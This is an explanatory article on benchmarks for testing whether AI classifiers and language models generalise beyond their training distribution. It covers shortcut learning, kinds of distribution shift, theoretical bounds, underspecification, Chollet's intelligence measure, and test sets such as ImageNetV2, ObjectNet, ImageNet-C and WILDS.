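# Benchmarks for robust and trustworthy AI: testing whether systems generalise beyond their training distribution

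## Why a good test score may not carry over

Out-of-distribution testing measures how well an AI system handles cases unlike the examples it learned from. A machine-learning system learns by fitting examples, such as photographs labelled with the animals they show, questions paired with answers, or long stretches of text. Researchers then test the system on a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Some systems score very well but then fail on cases that a person would consider similar. Researchers want to know when this will happen and how to test for it in advance.

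### Random splits

Suppose a team collects 10,000 chest X-rays with their diagnoses, shuffles them, trains a system on 8,000 and keeps the other 2,000 for the test. The system was not trained on those 2,000 scans, so it cannot pass by memorising them. As Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), this procedure assumes that training and test cases come from one distribution, and the shuffle ensures that they do. The training distribution is the range of cases that the training data came from, including how often each kind of case occurs. New cases from the same source are in-distribution. If the system gets 95 percent of the 2,000 scans right, its accuracy on further in-distribution scans is very probably within about one percentage point of 95 percent.

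A good score on scans from some hospitals does not show that a model will work on scans from others. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that did well on scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia using how common it was there. A random split puts scans from every hospital in both the training and test sets, so the token is as useful in testing as in training.

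The token is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what makes the answer right. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this by training a small neural network (layers of simple numerical units with adjustable connections between them) to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network could have learned at least three rules from this data: use the shape, count the white pixels (the moons were smaller), or use the position. It used the position, and did no better than guessing once the shapes moved to other places. Testing it on more pictures with the old layout would never have exposed this. The same problem is well known in animal psychology. In one maze experiment, rats seemed to have remarkable colour vision, but the effect disappeared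 when the researchers controlled for the smell of the paint.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is the difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it is later used on. Out-of-distribution (OOD) cases are those that differ from the training distribution in a way we can describe.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule that links them to correct answers stays the same. For example, a program trained to read totals off one supermarket's receipts might be given another chain's receipts, which have a different layout. Diversity shift is a similar but slightly broader notion, in which the test cases come from a region that the training data doesn't cover. That region need not be far from the training data. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) took 40 numerical datasets, removed connected regions from the middle of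 each, trained models on the remaining data and tested them on the removed regions. A model that adds up smooth curves lost less of its performance there than LightGBM, a strong method based on decision trees.

Correlation shift happens when a shortcut that a model learned in training stops working. Cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, and a classifier that relies on the grass will miss a cow on a beach.

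Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, put numbers on diversity and correlation shift. Write $p$ for the training data, $q$ for the test data and $y$ for the right answer, and let $z$ be a feature that does not determine the answer, such as the background of a photograph. Let $S$ contain the backgrounds that occur in only one of the two sets, and $T$ those that occur in both but go with different answers. Then

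$$D_{\text{div}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_S |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz, \qquad D_{\text{cor}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_T \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz.$$

Correlation shift and diversity shift both range from 0 to 1. Suppose half the training photographs show grass and half show sand. On grass, 90 percent contain a cow and the rest a camel, and on sand the proportions are reversed. If the test photographs swap the two backgrounds, correlation shift is 0.8 and diversity shift is 0. If every test photograph shows snow, correlation shift is 0 and diversity shift is 1.

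Ye and colleagues compared ordinary training with 15 methods designed for OOD data. Most of the methods beat ordinary training on at most one of the two kinds of shift. Calling a method "robust" therefore means little without naming the shift. In the usual technical sense, robustness means maintaining performance under a stated shift or disturbance.

These formulas do not cover concept shift, in which the rule connecting inputs to answers changes, because Ye and colleagues assume that this rule stays the same. For example, if a shop cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14, a request on day 20 that should have been approved last year should now be refused. Broad training does not remove the problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, points out that the task rule can still change afterwards. A fair test of concept shift has to give the system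 some notice of the new rule, since nobody could guess it from the old cases.

### Copying even numbers

A number puzzle illustrates the logic of OOD testing. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (1998) gives the pairs 2–2, 4–4, 6–6 and 8–8 and asks what goes with 7. Most people would answer 7. But the rule "copy the number if it is even, otherwise subtract 1" also fits all four pairs, and it gives 6.

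Marcus tested neural networks on a version of this. The network has five inputs and five outputs, one for each digit of a binary number from 0 to 31, and its task is to reproduce the input. It trains on the sixteen even numbers, which all end in 0 in binary, and is then tested on the sixteen odd numbers, which all end in 1.

| Input | In training? | "Copy every digit" | "Copy the first four, always end in 0" |
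|---|---|---|---|
| 00010 (2) | yes | 00010 | 00010 |
| 01010 (10) | yes | 01010 | 01010 |
| 11110 (30) | yes | 11110 | 11110 |
| 00011 (3) | no | 00011 | 00010 |
| 01011 (11) | no | 01011 | 01010 |
| 11111 (31) | no | 11111 | 11110 |

The two rules agree on every even number and disagree on every odd one. An ordinary evaluation would hold out a few even numbers at random, and both rules would score 100 percent.

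A standard network, in which every input connects to every output, learns the rule in the right-hand column. Training changes the connection from input $i$ to output $j$ by $\Delta w_{ij} = -\eta\,\delta_j x_i$, where $x_i$ is the input's value, $\delta_j$ reflects the error at the output and $\eta$ sets the step size. The last input is 0 in every training case, so the connections from it never change. The last output's target is also always 0, so that output settles at 0. Marcus found that adding layers or making them larger made no difference.

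Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, ran the task again and averaged the results over 100 training runs. The standard network got 100 percent of the even numbers right and 12 percent of the odd ones, presumably because of lucky starting values. A convolutional network, which applies one set of connection weights at every position, got 100 percent on both. It can compute strictly fewer functions than the standard network, but it succeeds because it has to apply whatever it learns about copying one digit to all five.

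The training data do not rule out the standard network's answer. Marcus acknowledges this in a later chapter, *Relations between Variables* (2003), where he calls the inference from 1111 to 1110 "perfectly consistent with the data", though few if any people would make it. The answer counts as wrong because of what people meant by the task. An OOD test therefore needs both a case where two rules give different answers and a defensible reason for preferring one of them. Many readers dismissed Marcus's task because they saw no such reason.

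A pass can also be misleading. Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018), in *Extrapolation in NLP*, found several ways to make a simple network trained on even binary numbers pass a test on odd ones. In one, which they call a cheap hack, they swapped the inputs so that the digit 0 was fed in as 1 and the digit 1 as 0. The last digit of an even number is always 0, so the last input was now always on during training. Its connections therefore received updates, and the error on odd numbers fell almost to nothing. The trick would fail if two digits were frozen in the training data instead of one. The same paper reports a broader objection from the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who argues that no method extrapolates and that apparent extrapolation is interpolation in a representation that makes the old and new cases look alike. Mitchell and colleagues respond with the example of Halley,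 who predicted a comet's return by applying Newton's law to an orbit twice as long as any Newton had known. Dietterich could reply that Newton's law is itself a representation of this kind. Either way, evaluators need to find out which representation a system has acquired.

The failure also depends on the type of network. *Anchor function* (2024) describes a related task, copying whichever item follows a marker. A transformer, the design behind current language models, generalised well after 600 examples, while an older recurrent design needed about 2,200. A fully connected network failed even with about 70 times as many parameters as the transformer. A 2026 language model copies odd binary numbers without trouble, but its training text contained many of them, so its success does not show which of the two rules it learned. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) notes that it is hard to say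 what is truly OOD for a model trained on so much text. The paper creates a clear case by training a small model from scratch on machine-written children's stories, which were expected to contain no typing errors, and then introducing such errors.

### Marcus's case for robust AI, and the case for more data

More than twenty years after the copying task, Marcus (2020) used it in *The Next Decade in AI* to introduce a broader argument. He uses "robust" more broadly than the technical sense above, to mean AI that applies its knowledge dependably to many different kinds of problem and can carry what it learns from one setting to another as an ordinary adult would. He contrasts this with "pointillistic" intelligence, which handles many cases but fails on others that seem much the same. One system for learning arithmetic could add together as many as six ones but went wrong at seven. When GPT-2,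 then a leading language model, was given a story in which six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join, it continued that there were now seventeen.

Marcus thought that more data alone would probably not fix this. He proposed combining neural networks with symbol manipulation, meaning explicit operations on variables, as in algebra or ordinary computer programs. An operation such as "copy $x$" works for any $x$, including one the system has not seen before. He wanted new benchmarks that demand reasoning over background knowledge, such as working out who in *Romeo and Juliet* believes what, and when. He also wanted to find out how successful systems work, since a good score doesn't show whether a system's parts amount to operations on variables.

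Leading models now answer the frog question correctly, largely because of the growth in data and computing power that Marcus doubted. People who backed that growth argued that if training covers enough situations, few are left outside it. A compact version of this argument comes from robotics. Tobin and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a robot's vision system entirely in simulation, varying textures, lights, camera positions and stray objects at random without trying for realism. The hope, as *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) puts it, was that the real world could then appear "as just another variation".

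Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, recalls in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), that GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of literary text and generalised poorly to other kinds. He says models began to generalise with GPT-2, which learned from a wide range of internet text. Given a list of house sizes and prices, the model would continue the pattern, performing a rough linear regression, though "it's never seen that exact thing before". Amodei expects the same from reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks for reward. He says the many practice tasks are meant to get models to generalise, not to cover every skill. He concedes that it is a puzzle why models need trillions of words when people do not.

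Tobin's argument is about coverage, and it predicts trouble on cases the training data doesn't cover. Amodei argues instead that breadth produces abilities that extend beyond the coverage, so a model might well acquire abstract rules without anyone building them in. Against the coverage argument, Geirhos and colleagues observe that very large datasets still contain shortcuts, because cows still tend to appear on grass however many photographs one collects. *From Approximation to Emergence* accepts that broad training makes many new domains "less exotic", but adds that, as a result, a model can look robust merely because the benchmark resembles its training data. A high score on familiar-looking questions is equally consistent with Marcus's account and Amodei's. Only cases beyond the coverage could distinguish the two accounts, and outsiders can seldom identify such cases for the largest models.

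### Robust, abstract, trustworthy

Writers on this subject often conflate the claims that a system is robust, that it has learned an abstract rule, and that people can trust it. Even for a machine that copies five digits, one of these claims can be true while another is false.

A lookup table that lists all 32 five-digit binary numbers is robust to a shift from even inputs to odd ones. But it has no abstract rule, if an abstract rule is a relation that holds whatever items fill it. Marcus excludes tables for this reason, and this one would fail on a six-digit number. A pattern learner, whose success depends on a case resembling its training cases, can also be robust to every shift that its training happened to cover. A network that has the exact copying rule is still not robust to noise that turns a 1 in its input into a 0, because it will copy the 0.

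Trustworthiness requires more than accuracy and reliability. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats trust as a question of whether relying on a system is justified for its intended use. *Update Opacity* (2026) cites an international technical specification that defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way". Its components include accountability, privacy and controllability as well as accuracy and reliability. A system that copies flawlessly but leaks patients' record numbers fails on privacy. Marcus says in a footnote that reliability is only one of many prerequisites for trustworthiness.

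Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. To test robustness, researchers collect new cases or alter old ones and compare the scores. To test whether a system has learned an abstract rule, they have to know what its training left out. Some train a system themselves and withhold part of the task. Others write puzzles that no system should have seen, as in the ARC-AGI benchmarks, or examine the computation inside the network. Judging whether a system can be trusted requires all of this evidence, as well as evidence of how well its confidence matches its accuracy, what it does in situations its instructions don't cover, and how it has performed in use. How much a finite set of test cases can establish about untested cases is partly a mathematical question.

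## What theory says a test can show

### No free lunch

Without some assumption about how new cases relate to old ones, there is no reason to expect one learning method to beat another on cases it has not seen. David Wolpert proved this in the 1990s, in results known as the no-free-lunch theorems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the idea with oatmeal. Someone eats a bowl each morning for three days and, before each one, predicts from the earlier bowls whether it will be tasty. Eight histories are possible. Whatever method the person uses, one history produces no mistakes, three produce one, three produce two, and one produces three. If all eight are equally likely, every method is wrong half the time on average, whether it predicts that good oatmeal will continue or stop.

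The same counting argument applies to Marcus's digit-copying task. If every way of answering the sixteen odd numbers is equally likely to be the intended one, the rules "copy every digit" and "always end in 0" have the same expected score on those numbers, and success on the even numbers is no reason to prefer either rule.

The real world does not fit the assumption that all problems are equally likely. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the example of a sky that has been blue for a thousand years. If all sequences of colours were equally likely, the sky would be as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, agrees that the theorems are not an argument for this assumption, which he uses as a tool for comparing methods. But he adds that pointing to patterns in the real world isn't enough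 to justify a method. A method that does better than random on some problems must do correspondingly worse on others, so its users need a reason to think that their own problems are among those that suit it.

Wolpert applies this to hidden test sets. Researchers normally choose whichever candidate scores best on held-out data. On average over all possible problems, choosing the candidate that scores worst would work just as well. The usual preference therefore rests on an assumption about which problems occur. Wolpert says that nobody has written this assumption down, although every contest with a hidden test set depends on it.

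Sterkenburg and Grünwald think Wolpert puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, since he never justified treating all problems as equally likely. Without that premise, a weaker result still holds: for any method that works from data alone, there is some problem on which it fails and another method succeeds. They argue that standard methods also take a model that the user picks for the problem, and that we can justify the methods relative to that choice. I see little practical difference here for someone designing a test.

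Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, propose that real data tend to have low Kolmogorov complexity, which would help explain why learning works so often. The Kolmogorov complexity of a dataset is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Fewer than two in a million random strings of bits can be shortened by 20 bits or more, but real datasets compress well. Neural networks also favour simple patterns. When Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data, on subjects such as flight delays, into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs, the networks still fitted the correct labels more readily than random ones.

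Simplicity also gives a guarantee. Let $\hat R$ be a classifier's error on $n$ training cases, $R$ its error on new ones, and $K$ roughly the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R \le \hat R + \sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For a 1,000-bit classifier trained on 100,000 cases, the error on new cases is at most about 6 percentage points above the training error, with 95 percent confidence. This bound holds only if the new cases come from the training distribution. Simplicity doesn't settle Marcus's puzzle either, because "copy the last digit" and "write 0" are both very short programs.

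### A bound on error after a shift

In 2010 Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound that does apply when the distribution changes. Let $S$ be the source, meaning the training distribution, and $T$ the target, the distribution that the system meets later. Let $h$ be a classifier that answers yes or no, chosen from a set $H$ of classifiers that the learner could have produced. Then

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}d(S,T) + \lambda.$$

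Here $\varepsilon_T(h)$ and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ are the classifier's error rates on the target and the source. Half the divergence, $\tfrac12 d(S,T)$, is the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in $H$, between how often the pair disagrees on the source and how often it disagrees on the target. It lies between 0 and 1. The last term, $\lambda$, is the sum of the source and target error rates of $h^*$, the classifier in $H$ for which that sum is lowest.

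In the proof, when $h$ is wrong on a target case, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target is at most $\tfrac12 d(S,T)$ higher than on the source, where they disagree only when one of them is wrong. Adding up the error rates and the $\tfrac12 d(S,T)$ term gives the bound.

Suppose a pneumonia classifier is wrong on 5 percent of scans at hospital A. The best compromise is wrong on 2 percent at A and 3 percent at B, so $\lambda$ is 0.05. If no pair's disagreement rate differs by more than 10 percentage points between the hospitals, the classifier's error at B is at most $0.05+0.10+0.05=0.20$.

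Now suppose a metal token shows on 80 percent of A's scans and 10 percent of B's. A flexible network could implement two classifiers that disagree on every scan where the token is visible and agree on all others. Half the divergence is then at least 0.70, and the bound rises to at least 0.80, which is worse than tossing a coin. Our classifier may ignore the token and be wrong on only 6 percent of B's scans, but the bound stays the same because it depends on the worst pair in $H$. Large networks can detect almost any difference between two hospitals, so their divergence is often close to its maximum.

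Calculating $\lambda$ is also a practical problem, because it requires correct diagnoses for B's scans, and anyone who has those can measure the classifier's error at B directly.

### Equal scores, different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that two models from the same training procedure, with the same test score, often behave differently on other kinds of data. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

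Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns: $\beta$, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and $D$, the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of $\beta-1/D$, and the early data determine only this difference. A disease with $\beta=0.4$ and $D=5$ grows at 0.2 a day, and so does one with $\beta=0.25$ and $D=20$. But the five-day disease peaks with about 15 percent of the population infected at once, and the twenty-day disease with about 48 percent. The values the fitting procedure returns depend on where it starts.

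D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, which sets, for example, the network's starting values. They also trained 30 versions of BiT, a larger model that had first learned from a much bigger collection. They tested all the models on ordinary photographs, on heavily distorted versions, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

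| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Copies that scored almost the same on ordinary photographs varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary photographs was a poor guide to its score on the distorted images. The effect was much smaller for changes in brightness, so the amount of underspecification depends on the shift. BiT was far more accurate on every test, but its copies' scores still diverged.

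The same thing happened with a model for detecting diabetic eye disease. Ten copies varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set, although there were only 287 such images. Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Two copies had nearly the same calibration on the four familiar camera types, but clearly different calibration on the new one.

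The problem with the metal token is different, because the token helps to predict pneumonia in the training data, so retraining will tend to produce a model that uses it again. In an underspecified procedure, the good rule and the bad one fit the training data equally well, and which one the model learns depends on chance. A test result therefore applies only to the particular model tested, and a retrained copy needs its own test. Few developers could afford to train a current large language model fifty times, so it is hard to know how large this effect is for the systems people use most.

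### How many training domains are enough

An obvious remedy is to train on data from more hospitals. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) worked out how many are needed. Each hospital is a domain, meaning a distribution of cases with their correct answers. They assume that at least one available classifier performs fairly well at every hospital, and that the training hospitals are a random sample from the same population as the future ones. The hospitals don't have to resemble each other in any particular way.

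The answer depends on a quantity called the domain shattering dimension. Its definition uses an error threshold $\tau$, say 30 percent, and a margin $\alpha$, say 5 points. With these values, a classifier does well at a hospital if its error is below 25 percent and badly if its error is above 30 percent. The available classifiers "shatter" a pair of hospitals, A and B, if one does well at both, one does badly at both, one does well at A and badly at B, and one does badly at A and well at B. A classifier that does well at A may then do well or badly at B. The domain shattering dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set of hospitals for which every combination of good and bad results is achieved by some classifier.

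Dwork and colleagues choose the classifier whose worst error across the $n$ training hospitals is lowest. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of all hospitals at which its error exceeds $\tau$ is at most a constant times

$$\frac{d\log^2 n+\log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

They also prove that no method can do much better in general, although they have to enlarge the family of domains slightly to prove it. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the share of hospitals where the classifier fails takes about twice as many training hospitals.

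Ordinary training minimises the average error, which can favour a classifier that fails in some settings. Suppose one classifier is wrong on 30 percent of cases at every hospital, while another is perfect at half the hospitals and wrong on 50 percent of cases at the rest. The second has the lower average error, 25 percent, but is no better than guessing at half the hospitals.

The domain shattering dimension $d$ is at most a constant times $v\log(1/\alpha)$, where $v$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of individual cases that the classifiers can label in every possible way. So if a set of classifiers is simple enough to be learned from one hospital's data, a finite number of hospitals is enough to learn across hospitals. For large neural networks, $v$ is so large that the bound is not useful, though the number of hospitals needed may be far lower. If all the hospitals are similar enough,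 by a measure adapted from Ben-David's divergence, $d$ is 1.

The result still depends on random sampling. Hospitals that volunteer their data may have better equipment than those that don't, in which case the guarantee does not cover the others.

### Chollet's measure of intelligence

In these results, the task stays the same and only the cases change. François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed in 2019 that tests of intelligence should measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He argued that skill alone is a poor guide to intelligence because developers can achieve a high score at chess or Go by giving a system enough training data or built-in knowledge.

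Chollet ranks systems by how unfamiliar a situation they can handle. A noughts-and-crosses program that works through every position does not generalise, since nothing about the game is uncertain. Local generalisation, which he also calls robustness, means handling new cases of a known task, such as new photographs of cats. Broad generalisation means handling a whole category of tasks, including situations the developer did not foresee. A robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would generalise broadly. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, as people can.

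Chollet also distinguishes situations that are new only to the system from those that are new to its developer as well. A chess program regularly faces positions it has never encountered, but its developer knew the rules of chess and designed the program for them. He reserves the term "developer-aware generalisation" for success in situations that are new to both. Swapping 0s and 1s in the copying task does not meet this standard, because the odd numbers were new to the network but the researchers knew they were coming and chose an encoding that would work.

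His formal measure averages over many tasks and ways of learning them. Leaving out the weights, each contributes

$$\text{skill reached}\times\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}.$$

Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it gains while learning. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on the same task, one with 20 units of priors and experience combined and the other with 1,000. The first scores fifty times as high. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the final solution that is missing from the best solution to the training situations. It is close to 0 if the training solution already works on the test, and 1 if that solution is no help.

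In *On a measure of intelligence*, Gurevich (2024) objects that this share depends on the programming language used to measure it. Suppose the full solution takes 100 bits and the missing part takes 1 bit, for a difficulty of 1/100. In another language, both programs might be a million bits longer. The difficulty would then be 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1. Fixing one language in advance would remove the ambiguity, but no program can compute these lengths in general, or even approximate them to within a fixed error. Gurevich doesn't think these problems invalidate the proposal, because its central idea does not need the formalism.

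When Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant for his view, Valiant raised the more basic question of what real phenomenon the measure corresponds to. People use the word "intelligence" for many things, including whatever IQ tests measure. Gurevich accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that.

For large models, the most serious difficulty is measuring the denominator. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the problem for the puzzle benchmarks built on Chollet's ideas. A developer could have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results. Each test puzzle would still be new to the system, even though its developer had anticipated puzzles much like it. The foundation suspects that something like this has happened, intentionally or not.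 When Google's Gemini 3 worked on puzzles presented as grids of numbers, its written reasoning used the benchmark's own colour for each number, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark.

The foundation's latest benchmark counts how many actions a system needs to solve an unfamiliar game. This is much easier to measure than Chollet's ratio, and it penalises blind trial and error. But it measures efficiency only by actions in the game, so it leaves out reasoning steps that don't affect the game, what the system learned before the test, and how much training that took.

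### What a finite test can support

Suppose developers have finished a classifier and want to know whether its error is below 10 percent at most of the hospitals on a national list. They pick 59 at random, none of which they used in training, and collect enough scans from each to measure the error reliably. The classifier meets the standard at all 59. If it failed at more than 5 percent of the listed hospitals, the chance of this result would be less than about $0.95^{59}$, or just under 5 percent. The developers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the classifier meets the standard in at least 95 percent of the hospitals on the list. They don't need to know the domain shattering dimension, because they fixed the classifier before testing it.

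This is a strong claim, but it covers only that classifier, that list and the conditions at the time. It does not cover a copy trained with another seed, a hospital abroad or a scanner released next year. To extend the claim to such cases, the developers would need another reason to expect the same performance, such as evidence that the classifier relies on the lungs and not on the token.

Nobody has a list of everything that people will ask a general-purpose language model, so evaluators cannot sample from it at random. They can define a narrower set of changes, such as rewording a question or replacing its numbers, and sample from that. A good result then supports a claim about those changes, if the sampled questions represent the rest of the set.

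## New and altered test sets for classifiers

Many studies of distribution shift take a trained classifier and change only the test data. Most use image classifiers trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories such as "toucan" and "pelican". The usual test set is another 50,000 photographs from the same collection.

### Collecting ImageNet again

By 2019 researchers had been tuning classifiers against ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs for almost ten years, which might have inflated the scores. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) repeated the original procedure to build a new test set of 10,000 photographs, ImageNetV2. They took photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same period as the originals, and crowd workers followed the original instructions to pick out those that showed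 the right object.

Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model went from 82.9 to 72.2 percent. Luck cannot explain this, because a sample of 10,000 measures accuracy to within about one point. Over-tuning is also an unlikely explanation. The newest models had the most tuning behind them, so they should have gained least on fresh photographs, but accuracy on the new set rose slightly faster than accuracy on the old one. In percentages, the scores lay close to the line

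$$\text{new} = 1.11\times\text{old} - 20.2.$$

A model that scores 60 percent on the old test scores about 46 percent on the new one, and a model that scores 80 percent drops to about 69 percent. The ranking of the models hardly changes.

Recht and colleagues suspect that the cause is small differences in how the crowd workers chose photographs. For each photograph, they recorded the share of workers who had selected it. Models scored 2.1 points higher on average than on the original test when the team kept only the most often selected photographs, and 11.8 points lower when it matched the shares to those of the original photographs. The team had checked the labels in both sets. The matching may have made the test harder, because ten or so workers give only a rough estimate of how recognisable a photograph is. Some difficult photographs will have got a high share by luck.

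The new photographs were barely harder for people. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, two human labellers were 0.9 and 0.7 percentage points less accurate on the new test set than on the old one. Models were 5 to 8 points less accurate under the same scoring, which allowed a photograph to have several correct labels.

### Unusual poses and corrupted images

People who upload a photograph of a chair usually show it upright and in a suitable room. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) removed these regularities by paying people to photograph household objects in their own homes. Instructions on each worker's phone randomly assigned one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations of the object. The 5,982 workers took 95,824 photographs, of which the team kept 50,000, showing 313 kinds of object. On the 113 kinds also in ImageNet, leading classifiers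 from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than they did on ImageNet.

Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop to the random poses and settings, since the objects are mostly centred and unobstructed, which should make them easier to recognise. A few of the rotations are hard for people too. The test set covers only objects that people can safely pick up and move around indoors, and some kinds of object still tend to have a particular colour.

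In ImageNet-C, the photographs are the original ones with computer-generated damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. Some corruptions are harder than others, so they compared each model's errors with those of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

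$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{model}}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

Suppose a model gets 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 percent of foggy photographs wrong at the five levels, and AlexNet gets 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 percent wrong. The model's corruption error for fog is its total divided by AlexNet's, $200/300$, or 67 percent. The benchmark's main score averages this figure over all 15 corruptions.

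ResNet-50 scored 76.7 percent. On clean photographs it made 55 percent as many errors as AlexNet, so it lost much of its advantage when the photographs were corrupted. It did best on changes in brightness (57 percent) and worst on a blur like frosted glass (89 percent). Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculated a relative score, which subtracts each model's errors on clean photographs before dividing. By that measure ResNets were no more robust than AlexNet, and perhaps slightly less, because their gains on corrupted photographs came from improvement on photographs in general.

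Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the benchmark's 15 corruptions. Earlier studies had found that training a network on one kind of blur did not prepare it for other kinds, so a model trained on these 15 could score well and still fail on corruptions outside the benchmark.

### Adversarial perturbations

Snow and fog do not depend on which classifier is looking at the picture. An adversarial perturbation is a small change that someone computes in order to make a particular classifier fail on a particular image. Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct label, $c$ for a corruption and $\delta$ for a change to the image no larger than some budget $b$. The two kinds of robustness are then

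$$\text{average case: } \mathbb{E}_{c}\,\Pr[f(c(x))=y], \qquad \text{worst case: } \Pr\big[f(x+\delta)=y\ \text{for every}\ \|\delta\|\le b\big].$$

Suppose a classifier recognises a photograph under 999 of 1,000 small changes. The photograph scores 0.999 on the average measure and 0 on the worst-case measure. The average is the right measure for a camera in bad weather. The worst case matters more when someone is trying to get a banned picture past a filter, because they can search for the one change that works.

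Evaluators usually cannot check every possible change, so they report accuracy under the strongest attack they could find, and accuracy in the true worst case may be lower. Hendrycks and Dietterich observe that new attacks quickly broke many published defences. One of these defences still made classifiers' answers steadier under ordinary small changes, such as a slight tilt.

### Shifts that occur in use

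Altered photographs may not resemble the images a system receives after release. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) therefore brings together ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as new wildlife cameras, later satellite images and different product reviewers. One has about 456,000 small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the classifier must decide whether each contains a tumour. Standard models got 93.2 percent right on new images from the training hospitals, but 70.3 percent on images from a hospital not in the training data. Earlier work suggests that the main difference between hospitals is how their laboratories stain tissue.

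Part of such a drop can occur because the new test images are harder, even for a model trained on similar ones. In another of the datasets, models learn to find heads of wheat in photographs of European fields and are then tested on North American ones. If wheat grows more densely in the new fields, the heads are harder to tell apart, and even a model trained there would do worse. Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second model on a mixture that included some images from the test regions. It scored 63.3 percent on those regions, against 49.6 percent for the model trained without them, so the shift itself accounted for about 14 points of the drop.

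The tumour comparison has no such control, because the 93.2 and 70.3 percent figures come from different hospitals' slides. But in *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many models on the same data, and some reached about 95 percent on the new hospital's slides, so those slides are not inherently too difficult.

WILDS cannot be used to estimate how often real shifts lower performance, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets with large drops. They left out several realistic shifts that had little effect, including product reviews from new categories and later years, and road scenes from new places.

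### Effective robustness

A more accurate classifier tends to do better on shifted tests as well. A new training method can therefore raise a shifted score without making the model any more robust than others of the same accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a correction for this. Let $\text{acc}_1$ be a model's accuracy on the ordinary test and $\text{acc}_2$ its accuracy on the shifted one. Let $\beta$ be the shifted accuracy that standard models with the same ordinary accuracy achieve, read off a fitted line. The model's effective robustness is

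$$\rho = \text{acc}_2 - \beta(\text{acc}_1).$$

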